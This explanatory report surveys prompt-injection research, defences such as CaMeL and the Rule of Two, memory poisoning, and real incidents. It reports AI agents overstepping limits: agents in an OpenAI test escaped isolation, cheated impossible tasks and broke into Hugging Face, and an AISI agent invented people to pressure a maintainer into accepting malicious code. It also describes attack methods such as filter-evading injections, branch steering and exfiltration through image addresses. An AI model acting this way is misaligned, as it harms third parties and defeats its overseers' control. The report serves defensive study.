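Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported in the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which gives no rate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) only calls the model more resistant. The system card also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models compared, in tests without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products. A model can thus get better at ignoring strangers' instructions while remaining more willing than others to help a malicious user, which supports Willison's distinction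 between injection and jailbreaking.

Results for one model can also conflict. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection test, but placed it between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research organisation Simula, concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that the system card gives this little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a model can improve on one test and get worse on another. The analysis also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

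Comparing developers is harder still because they test different things. Meta, for instance, publishes results for its filters. According to VentureBeat, PromptGuard 2 and a second program that audits the agent's reasoning together cut attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6 to 1.75 per cent. Nasr and colleagues bypassed a filter from the same family more than 90 per cent of the time, so the 1.75 per cent figure may apply only to AgentDojo's known attacks.

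Having people attack several models in the same test gives a better comparison. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models weren't always more secure. Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. An attacker who doesn't know which model a firm uses would therefore do best to develop attacks on a resistant one.

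### Getting a model to reveal its instructions

System prompts have proved even harder to protect. *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny extracted Claude Fable 5.2's instructions from Anthropic's programming agent about two hours after the model's release in November 2026. Pliny posted 953,659 characters, including the definitions of 128 tools. Anthropic itself had published a 31,881-character system prompt for the model that day, about 3 per cent as long.

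Much of the extra material described what the agent could do, including about 330,000 characters of tool definitions. According to 凤凰网, other passages by default blocked the command for deleting files on a connected computer, and barred the model from trading shares or transferring money even with the user's permission. An attacker planning an injection could use these details to choose which tools to target and which requests to avoid.

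Competitors can also learn from leaked prompts. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares two versions from a public collection of leaks. The older prompt had long rules against bullet points, and the newer one relaxed several of them. Breunig reads such changes as a record of design decisions and of quirks in the model that the prompt has to correct.

Extraction is difficult to prevent because the model has to read its instructions to follow them. An instruction not to reveal the prompt is one more sentence that an attacker can try to override. A filter can look for the prompt's exact words in the answer, but it will miss a translation or a summary. After a single successful extraction, the attacker can publish the text, and nobody can recall it. The builder can then change the prompt, but the new version is open to the same attack.

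This is why developers are advised to keep secrets out of the system prompt. If the email assistant's prompt contains the access token for the customer files, anyone who extracts the prompt also gets the token. If the surrounding software stores the token and adds it to approved requests after the model has made them, a leaked prompt reveals only that there is a tool for opening customer files. An attacker could still try to misuse the tool through an injection, but couldn't steal the token.

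### Nine ways in which injections differ

All prompt injections exploit the missing boundary between instructions and data, but one defence may not stop them all, and one benchmark may not measure them all. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine properties, each with two possible values, that affect which defences can work. It includes a property only if it is distinct from the others and changes what information a defence needs, where the defence can act, or which assumptions it relies on.

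| Property | One value | The other value |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The system treats it as untrusted | The system treats it as trusted |
| Number of pieces | One text holds the whole attack | Several texts combine to form it |
| Visibility | The user can see it | The user's view hides it |
| Readability | A reader can understand it directly | A reader must first decode or translate it |
| Condition | It applies at once | It waits for a condition |
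| Lasting change | It affects the current work only | It changes the agent's memory or settings |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Part of the same subject |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only what the actions or answers contain |
| User's task | Disrupts it | Leaves it intact |

Some of these properties depend on the user's task as well as the attacker's words, so a filter that checks only the document cannot always distinguish an injection from a legitimate instruction.

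One invoice could contain several different attacks on the email assistant. An instruction to forward the invoice to a stranger adds an action, so a rule about recipients can stop it. That rule can't stop an instruction to report the invoice's $500 total as $50, because the assistant takes no extra action. A third instruction might tell the assistant to remember to copy every future invoice to the stranger. Once stored, that instruction may look like trusted guidance the next time it enters the context window, so the firm would also need to control what the assistant can write to its memory.

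Most benchmarks cover only part of this range. Chang and colleagues classified nine of them and found that they usually test a single, visible, readable instruction that takes effect immediately and changes nothing permanently. Larger collections are not necessarily more varied. LLMail-Inject, which came from a public competition, contains 208,095 different attack texts but only four attack scenarios.

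Nine two-valued properties give 2⁹ = 512 possible kinds of injection, too many to test thoroughly, so the researchers looked at pairs of properties. The 36 pairs have four combinations of values each, or 144 in total, and 19 of these combinations appear in none of the nine benchmarks. Of those 19, 15 are among the 36 combinations that use only values from the table's last column.

To test whether such gaps matter, the researchers took 40 AgentDojo cases in which GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, resisted every attack. They had another model rewrite each case so that the injection waited for a condition, stayed on the user's topic and changed only content. Seven of the 40 new attacks succeeded without MELON, and eight succeeded with it. MELON is poorly suited to conditional attacks because the condition may not hold in its second run, but a difference of one case is weak evidence of this.

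Two filters, a small classifier and a language model that removes suspicious instructions, each let three attacks through. The agent completed 90 per cent of users' tasks with the language-model filter and only 40 per cent with the classifier. With CaMeL, a defence built around the agent's model, one attack got through, but the agent completed 27.5 per cent of the tasks. Measuring only attack success would miss how many tasks the classifier and CaMeL stopped the agent from completing.

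The researchers had picked GPT-5.6-Luna partly because it resisted all 40 original attacks, so some rise in successful attacks was to be expected once the cases changed. Forty cases are also too few to give precise rates. But the experiment does show that even a recent model can resist every injection in one set and still fail on closely related ones, without an attacker who adapts to each failure.

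### When a test of prompts needs tools

AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if something changes in the simulated world, and the agent can change things only through its tools. If the firm removed the email assistant's tool for sending mail, the success rate of many attacks would fall to zero, even though the model might obey just as many hidden instructions as before. The score would improve because agent security had improved, while prompt security stayed the same.

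The score can still measure prompt security if the tools stay the same. In CAISI's experiment, the agent had the same tools against the old and new attacks, so the rise to 81 per cent shows how easily better-worded text could redirect the model. Testers can compare two models in the same way if both have identical tools and can carry out the injection task. To measure agent security instead, a tester would keep the model and the attacks fixed and narrow the permissions.

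Tests without tools avoid this ambiguity but don't measure most of the damage an attack could do. The StruQ experiment tested only whether a model would print a chosen phrase. Printing it shows directly that the attacker overrode the model's instructions, but not whether the same model would send customer files to a stranger.

Even a plain-text answer can have effects outside the chat. Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a spreadsheet cell contained an instruction for a model to put other customers' data inside a special character sequence in its answer. The model called no tool, but the Mac program displaying the answer interpreted the sequence and leaked the data by looking up an address that contained it, as ping did in the attack on Claude Code. A test that inspected only the model's tool calls would have missed the attack, and limits on the agent's tools would not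 have stopped it.

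## Experiments on agents: limiting what a deceived model can do

The firm with the email assistant would have less to fear from hidden instructions if the assistant were safe even when its model obeyed them. To test whether that is possible, researchers leave the model unchanged and change the software around it. The best-known attempt is CaMeL, which a team at Google DeepMind published in 2025. If such a system works, firms can secure an agent without first solving prompt injection, which would be good evidence that the two problems are separate.

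### How CaMeL works

CaMeL divides the work between two models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model can call tools but reads only the user's request and other trusted text, such as tool descriptions. The quarantined model reads emails, documents and web pages but has no tools. In Willison's version, the privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output only by a variable name. It can have the software display "$email-summary-1" without reading the summary, so a stranger's text can't cause it to make an extra tool call.

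The stranger's text can still change what goes into a call. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits the DeepMind team with finding this flaw. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, so an instruction hidden there can make it return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows its plan exactly but sends the document to the attacker.

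CaMeL therefore tracks where data came from. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it and makes the tool calls. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which somebody has to write in advance as ordinary code. The policy allows or denies the call, and in doubtful cases the system can ask the user.

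### The injected email inside CaMeL

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The plan fetches the emails, gives them to the quarantined model and displays the result. One email contains the hidden instruction to forward the customer's file. Even if the quarantined model follows this instruction, it can only return text, which ends up in the summary. The plan has no step that opens a customer file or sends mail, and nothing in the email can add one.

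The attacker has a better chance when the task already involves sending something. Say the employee asks the assistant to send a customer, Mrs Lind, the document she wanted. The privileged model might write this plan:

```
email   = latest_email(sender="Mrs Lind")
name    = ask_quarantined("Which document does she want?", email)
address = ask_quarantined("Where should it go?", email)
file    = open_document(name)
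send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

If Mrs Lind's email quotes an earlier message from the attacker, the hidden instruction could be in the quoted part. The quarantined model reads it and returns the attacker's address. The interpreter has labelled that address as coming from an email, and the firm's policy lets attachments go only to addresses in its customer register, so the interpreter blocks the last step or requires the employee's approval. The instruction could instead make the quarantined model return the name of another customer's document. The address is then correct, but Mrs Lind isn't allowed to read that document, so a policy that checks who may read it also stops the email.

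The design also gives some protection against a backdoor. If the trigger is a product code in an incoming email, it never reaches the privileged model, which writes the plan. But a trigger can also appear in the employee's own request, like the file paths in Hu and colleagues' poisoning experiment. The privileged model might then write a malicious step into the plan, and only the policy could stop it.

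### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent assigns work to several others. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The middle column of the table shows the results when each agent used CaMeL separately, and the last column shows the results for a version of CaMeL extended to groups of agents. They set no policies, so the results show only the effect of separating the plan from untrusted text.

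| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1 is the most informative case because it was just as easy to deceive in all three columns, yet attacks that had worked more than a third of the time almost always failed once the software around it changed. The lower rows are weaker evidence. Flash Lite completed only 27.8 per cent of ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out many of the attacks. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's score of zero may reflect the benchmark's known attacks rather than general resistance.

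Better-worded attacks defeated most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, but they should be less effective here because the planning model never reads the attacker's text. This is an inference from the design, and Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, found few tests of defences against adaptive attackers among the studies they examined.

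CaMeL made the agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the model had committed to a plan before it saw any data. An ordinary agent that finds a folder empty can look somewhere else, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for an empty folder.

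Other tests found larger drawbacks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the system the paper proposes. *CapLite* (2026) tested CaMeL on small models, where it let through 20 of 13,935 attacks but used about 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. Both papers promote rival systems, and one of Peters-Gill's co-authors helped to create CaMeL.

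Some of the variation comes from the planning model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 1.4 per cent of AgentDojo's travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.3 per cent with OpenAI's o4-mini. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing it, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add exact descriptions of what each tool returns. A firm that documents its tools well could probably avoid part of the loss.

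Operating a computer through its screen is harder still, because the planner can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write plans with branches for everything the agent might encounter, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo. The resulting agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models without the restriction.

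### What CaMeL still lets through

An attacker can target those branches. A plan for browsing the web might include a step that finds and closes any cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the model that reads the screen directed the click to the advertisement, which opened the attacker's site. The agent carried out only steps in its plan. The researchers call this attack branch steering. A policy can't easily prevent it, because the request for a click at certain coordinates looks the same whether the click closes a notice, deletes a file or opens a malicious page.

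The email assistant has a similar problem with the contents of its replies. A false bank account number from a supplier's letter can still reach Mrs Lind, because the reply goes to the right person. The firm could forbid replies containing anything from outside documents, but then the assistant couldn't answer many of her questions.

The design can't handle an order to do whatever the auditors ask, because the planner isn't allowed to read the emails that contain the steps. Foerster and colleagues regard such tasks as a basic limit of two-model designs.

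The labels can also be wrong. Suppose a plan sets the recipient to the firm's accountant and changes it to the auditor only if an email mentions an audit. If the email doesn't mention one, the recipient keeps its trusted label, even though the email's contents determined the choice. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identified this kind of gap in CaMeL's interpreter, and that their own extended version of the interpreter has the same gap.

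Even a refused tool call can leak private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs that, in one example plan, the two-model design leaks private notes without labels and keeps them secret with labels. The notes are no longer guaranteed to stay secret if the attacker can see the full text of refused requests. Showing the attacker only which tool the interpreter refused is harmless in that plan, so a firm has to be careful about what its error messages contain.

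CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL detects this only at the end, after the agent has spent time and money analysing the alert. Their addition, CaMeLoT, diagrams every path through the plan and checks rules about the order of steps before anything runs. This catches the missing approval early, so the system can have the planner repair the plan. Because the diagram simplifies loops, CaMeLoT may also reject some safe plans.

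### Two rules a firm can apply without new software

Most firms don't run anything like CaMeL, but they can use a simpler test from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside in one agent. An agent with only two of these poses much less risk of data theft, because the attacker lacks a way in, something to steal or a way to get it out. An ordinary web request counts as communication because, like ping, it can carry stolen data in an address. Vendors usually fix such leaks in their own products by blocking the outside communication, but they can't do that for a user who connects several companies' tools to one agent.

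Meta's rule covers more than theft. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three must be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by some other reliable check.

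The email assistant has all three. The table adapts Meta's own example of an email agent to show what the firm could change.

| Property the firm limits | How the assistant would work | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from senders the firm trusts | Service for new customers |
| Private data | It can't open customer files | Answers to most customers' questions |
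| Acting externally | It writes only to trusted recipients, or an employee approves the message | Speed and staff time |

Neither rule requires an estimate of how well the model resists injection, so both are easy to apply and check. They are cruder than CaMeL because they restrict a whole session, while CaMeL can allow one email and block the next. An attacker may also control a trusted sender's account, in which case the first row offers little protection.

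Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the Rule of Two because his own test didn't cover attacks that do damage without stealing data. He later objected that the rule classes an agent with no private data as safe even if it takes untrusted input and can change things, a combination that can still do harm. Meta states that the rule doesn't cover excessive permissions, agents' own mistakes or less serious results of injection, such as false statements in a reply.

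Both CaMeL and the Rule of Two pass difficult cases to a person. The DeepMind team admits that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that people who are constantly asked for approval may start agreeing to everything. If the assistant asks before writing to any new address, an employee might approve dozens of ordinary replies before the first malicious one. Meta likewise notes that its rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

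Replacing the person with a classifier has problems too. Tallam cites a test in which Claude Code's permission system missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. The test used deliberately ambiguous requests, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower, but a firm most needs the check in hard cases like these.

### Execution security for coding agents

Coding agents run commands on a real computer, so researchers have studied how to limit them more closely than most other agents. In July 2026, Rashidi sorted 39 papers on the subject into 17 categories. Five papers are about isolation, which means running the agent inside a boundary that hides most files and networks from it. Six are about access control, which means deciding whether to allow each action the agent attempts. Two are about changes between check and use, such as somebody replacing a price list after an employee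 approves sending it but before the agent sends it.

None of the isolation papers compares its method with an access-control method on a shared benchmark, so a firm can't tell from them which would stop more attacks or how much it would gain from using both. With poisoned tools, an agent approves a tool once and keeps trusting it after its description has changed. This problem, like changes between check and use, comes from relying on an old check, but Rashidi found no citations between the papers on the two problems.

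Missing citations are indirect evidence, and one person chose and sorted the papers. Eight of the categories contain only one paper each. Rashidi also excluded defences that work only on the text of prompts, so the review can't show how separate prompt security is from agent security. The review does suggest that agent security is not yet one field with shared tests.

Many developers restrict agents with denylists, which are lists of forbidden commands. An automated tool called ShellSieve tested 1,709 denylists from public code and found ways round 69.0 to 98.6 per cent of them, depending on the kind of bypass. For example, a list that forbids the usual command for deleting files may allow a short script that deletes them. A list of permitted actions would avoid that mistake but would block more legitimate work.

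The other result involves no attacker. Researchers ran coding agents about 7,500 times on harmless tasks and counted unrequested actions. Claude Code took such actions in 0.0 per cent of runs when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, and in 17.1 per cent when the prompt did not. The agent's access permissions covered these actions, so ordinary access rules would not have stopped them. The effective limit was a sentence in the prompt, which is awkward for anyone who wants agent security that doesn't depend on the prompt.

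### Passing instructions and permissions between agents

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each running CaMeL: one that coordinated the work, one that searched a database and one that sent messages. A user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

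The first two agents treated the hidden text as data and followed their plans. The coordinating agent's plan then inserted the summary into the sentence telling the third agent what to send. The third agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its planning model took the hidden instruction as part of a trusted request and added an email to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering, and it was how every successful attack against separate CaMeL agents in their benchmark worked.

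Their extended version sends instructions and data through different channels. The third agent's planner now reads only "send the provided content to the recipient", and the summary arrives as a labelled value that the planner can't see. This stopped the remaining attacks but lowered the AssetOpsBench task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average. The method works for agents arranged in a hierarchy. The researchers leave open what to do when agents write to each other freely or share a store of notes.

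Agents also pass on authority. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. It advises security teams to check who an agent is acting for. If an employee's agent asks a finance agent for payroll records, the finance agent's own access shouldn't determine whether the request is granted. Otherwise, the employee could get records that she couldn't open herself.

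Permissions also have to end at the right time, which is harder with agents because they work so fast. Suppose a stolen token keeps working for up to 60 seconds after the firm cancels it, and an agent makes ten calls a second. That allows as many as

10 × 60 = 600

unauthorised calls. If the agent has to renew its permission after every five calls, it can make at most five, however fast it works. Tallam describes a proof of this general point, and recommends checking permission throughout a task instead of once at the start. The numbers here are invented, and frequent renewal has its own cost, because the agent stops whenever the permission service is slow or unavailable.

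Checking every step isn't enough, as Tallam's example of the combined records showed. Tallam also cites an attack that splits a request into subtasks that each look acceptable but together break the firm's policy. It succeeded in 71 per cent of tests across 14 business scenarios. A system has to judge the whole task to stop this attack, but most of the rules above apply to a single call or a single agent.

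### Poisoned memory

An agent with a memory can carry a stranger's instruction into later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like the instruction to copy every future invoice to a stranger, except that the email presents the copying as the user's own preference. An agent that stores this false preference may act on it long after the email has left its context window.

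Their benchmark tests this with 155 sequences of ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The attacker adds text to one tool result and can't intervene again. Each later session starts with an empty context window, to which the software adds the user's request and whatever it retrieves from memory. The researchers count only what happens in these later sessions, so any success they record must have come through memory.

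They report two rates. The first is the share of sequences in which the attacker achieves their goal in at least one later session, and the second is the share of all later tasks in which the attacker achieves it. If two sequences each have ten later tasks and the attack works once, the first rate is 50 per cent and the second is 5 per cent. A firm can compare the two rates to see whether it faces an occasional lapse or a lasting change in behaviour.

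All five memory systems tested with MemoryDojo were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. When another model revised the poisoned text to suit a particular memory system, attack success rose by about 2 to 31 per cent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* had found a gap in benchmarks for attacks that span sessions, which MemoryDojo partly fills.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured each stage of such an attack. Assistants running GPT-5.5 stored a false memory about the user up to 99.8 per cent of the time. Once an assistant had retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 per cent of tests, depending on the model. The overall risk also depends on how often the assistant retrieves the memory, which a firm can influence through its choice of memory system. However, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026)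 found that storing and retrieving more, which helps agents with long tasks, also gives attackers more opportunities.

Memory poisoning begins as prompt injection, and a model that ignored the email would never store the false preference. But it belongs mainly to agent security, because the false preference stays in a memory store that the deployer controls. The model's weights are unchanged, and the original email may be gone. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* also found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning.

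Memory also creates a loophole in the Rule of Two, which applies to one session at a time. A firm might have its assistant read strangers' email in one session and open customer files in another. If both sessions use the same memory, text from the email can reach the second session, so the firm has to count the memory as untrustworthy input. CaMeL's labels could help in principle, if the memory kept a label with every note and the interpreter still treated notes from strangers' email as untrustworthy in later sessions.

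Deleting the original poisoned entry may not be enough. Yang and colleagues found that poison can spread within a memory, because an agent that acts on a false preference may record what it did as a new memory. The assistant can then pick up the same instruction from that record, even after the firm deletes the original. The firm has to find those later entries too, or restore the memory to a copy from before the email arrived and lose everything useful the assistant has stored since.

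## Incidents in deployed systems, sorted by what failed

The researchers who poisoned these memories knew what they had planted and where, but people investigating a real incident have to work out from incomplete logs which part of the system failed. Until they know, they can't tell who should repair it. Three recent cases fit fairly well under model, prompt and agent security. Two others, both from July 2026, are harder to place because there was no attacker.

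### Copying Claude through its answers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its model Claude, which means training their own models on Claude's answers. Developers also legitimately distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts broke Anthropic's terms of service, and the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

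| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it tried to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and censorship-safe replies to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Distillation gives the copier millions of worked examples for training another model to do similar things. It doesn't recover any weights, unlike the attack by Carlini and colleagues.

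A filter that checked these requests one at a time would have found little wrong with most of them. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, as any customer might. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on such prompts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Nobody had overridden Claude's instructions, so this was not a failure of prompt security.

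In response, Anthropic used software to look for these patterns, tightened checks on the kinds of account the copiers had used most, and warned other developers and cloud companies. It was also working to make Claude's answers less useful for training. These measures cannot recover the answers already taken, and banning accounts had limited effect because resellers replaced them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

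Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September, Anthropic was accusing seven developers of distilling Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The larger figure may include the earlier one, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting such traffic, so the increase doesn't show how much the copying grew.

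All these counts and accusations come from Anthropic, which also uses them to argue for restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic can count exchanges on its own service fairly reliably, but it gives no estimate of how much those exchanges improved the rival models, which is much harder to know.

The September disclosure also mentions illegally obtained API keys, the credentials that customers' software uses to reach Claude, so part of the copying depended on somebody failing to protect a key. The key's owner could cancel it, but only Anthropic could see that the requests made with it were part of a larger campaign.

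### EchoLeak and where its repair lay

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, documents and chats. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. If the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot might retrieve the email along with confidential documents. The instructions told the model to put details from those documents into the web address of an image. The program that displayed the answer then loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

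Aim's researchers had reported the flaw in January. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and said that no customer had been affected. Because there are no known losses, EchoLeak is better evidence that such an attack can work against a major product than evidence that criminals were using one.

Copilot had a filter for injected instructions. The researchers got past it by wording the email as if it were addressed to the human recipient, without mentioning Copilot or AI. Microsoft could have trained the filter to catch that wording, but an attacker could then have looked for another. Microsoft could also have stopped answers from loading images from addresses an outsider could use, which would block this route however the email was worded. Copilot also restricted links and images, but the researchers found exceptions.

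Microsoft said in its advisory that it had fully mitigated the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything. It didn't explain what it had changed, so outsiders can't tell whether it changed the prompt or the system around it. Blocking the route through which data could leave would be more dependable, and Willison had observed that vendors usually fix their own products this way. But this would protect only against data leaving by that route.

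### The Drift tokens

Drift is a chat agent, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, that companies put on their websites to answer potential customers. To record conversations and look up contacts, it held access tokens for those companies' other systems, often including their Salesforce databases.

Attackers stole these tokens and used them between 8 and 18 August 2025 to export data from Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers said the attack may have affected over 700 organisations. The attackers then searched the exported records for passwords and cloud keys that people had pasted into them. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its own access tokens in the data taken from its account and replaced them all.

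Salesloft's investigators found that someone had been in the company's GitHub account, where it kept its code, between March and June, and later reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens there. None of this required deceiving Drift's model or even sending it a message. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every token that connected Drift to Salesforce, which ended the exports. Each customer still had to find and replace any secrets in its stolen data.

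Drift is the clearest of the three cases because a model that never followed a stranger's instructions would not have prevented the theft. Narrower tokens would have limited it, since an attacker could have exported only the records that the chat agent needed. The case belongs under agent security because those 700 organisations had handed over the tokens in order to use the agent. It has little to do with AI, though, and a sceptic could reasonably call it an ordinary supply-chain breach, since the same theft could have happened to a calendar program with the same access.

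### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity. Nobody inside or outside OpenAI had told it to attack Hugging Face.

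OpenAI let two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and the chief scientist of the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

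Many of these agents had tasks that couldn't be done. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The version OpenAI was using didn't check how answers were obtained, so the break-in couldn't have improved their scores.

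The agents took some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they changed any public model or dataset. The agents also reached a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and an account at another service that OpenAI doesn't name, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). At OpenAI, they gained administrator access to a cluster of research computers.

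Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. The account described an attacker using an unknown model, possibly a jailbroken one. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials, as it would have done after an attack by a human. When its staff asked commercial models to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff instead used an open-weight model on their own computers.

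OpenAI tightened its controls on models and changed how it trains them. It isolated its test systems more strictly and required monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in tests or reinforcement learning. It told staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. It also began training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from anyone without the authority to give them.

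In a later test, OpenAI gave the model the system prompt and surrounding software from ChatGPT, and the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of task fell more than a hundredfold. This shows that the weights alone didn't determine how dangerous the agents were. OpenAI doesn't give separate figures for the prompt and the software, so it's unclear which had the larger effect.

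A team at OpenAI had already seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know what the board meant. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI was not running its systems for monitoring reasoning on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made that estimate with hindsight.

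### 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a related problem later the same month. It gave agents a simulated network to break into and ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in ten of the runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

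Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21 per cent, included at least one such action, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't represent ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. They are also a poor basis for comparing the two models, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

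The agents used internet access that AISI had given them for downloading tools, so they didn't break out of anything. Nobody had told them not to use that access against real people. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended limits. But agents with correct instructions sometimes went outside those limits too, so correcting the description would not have been enough.

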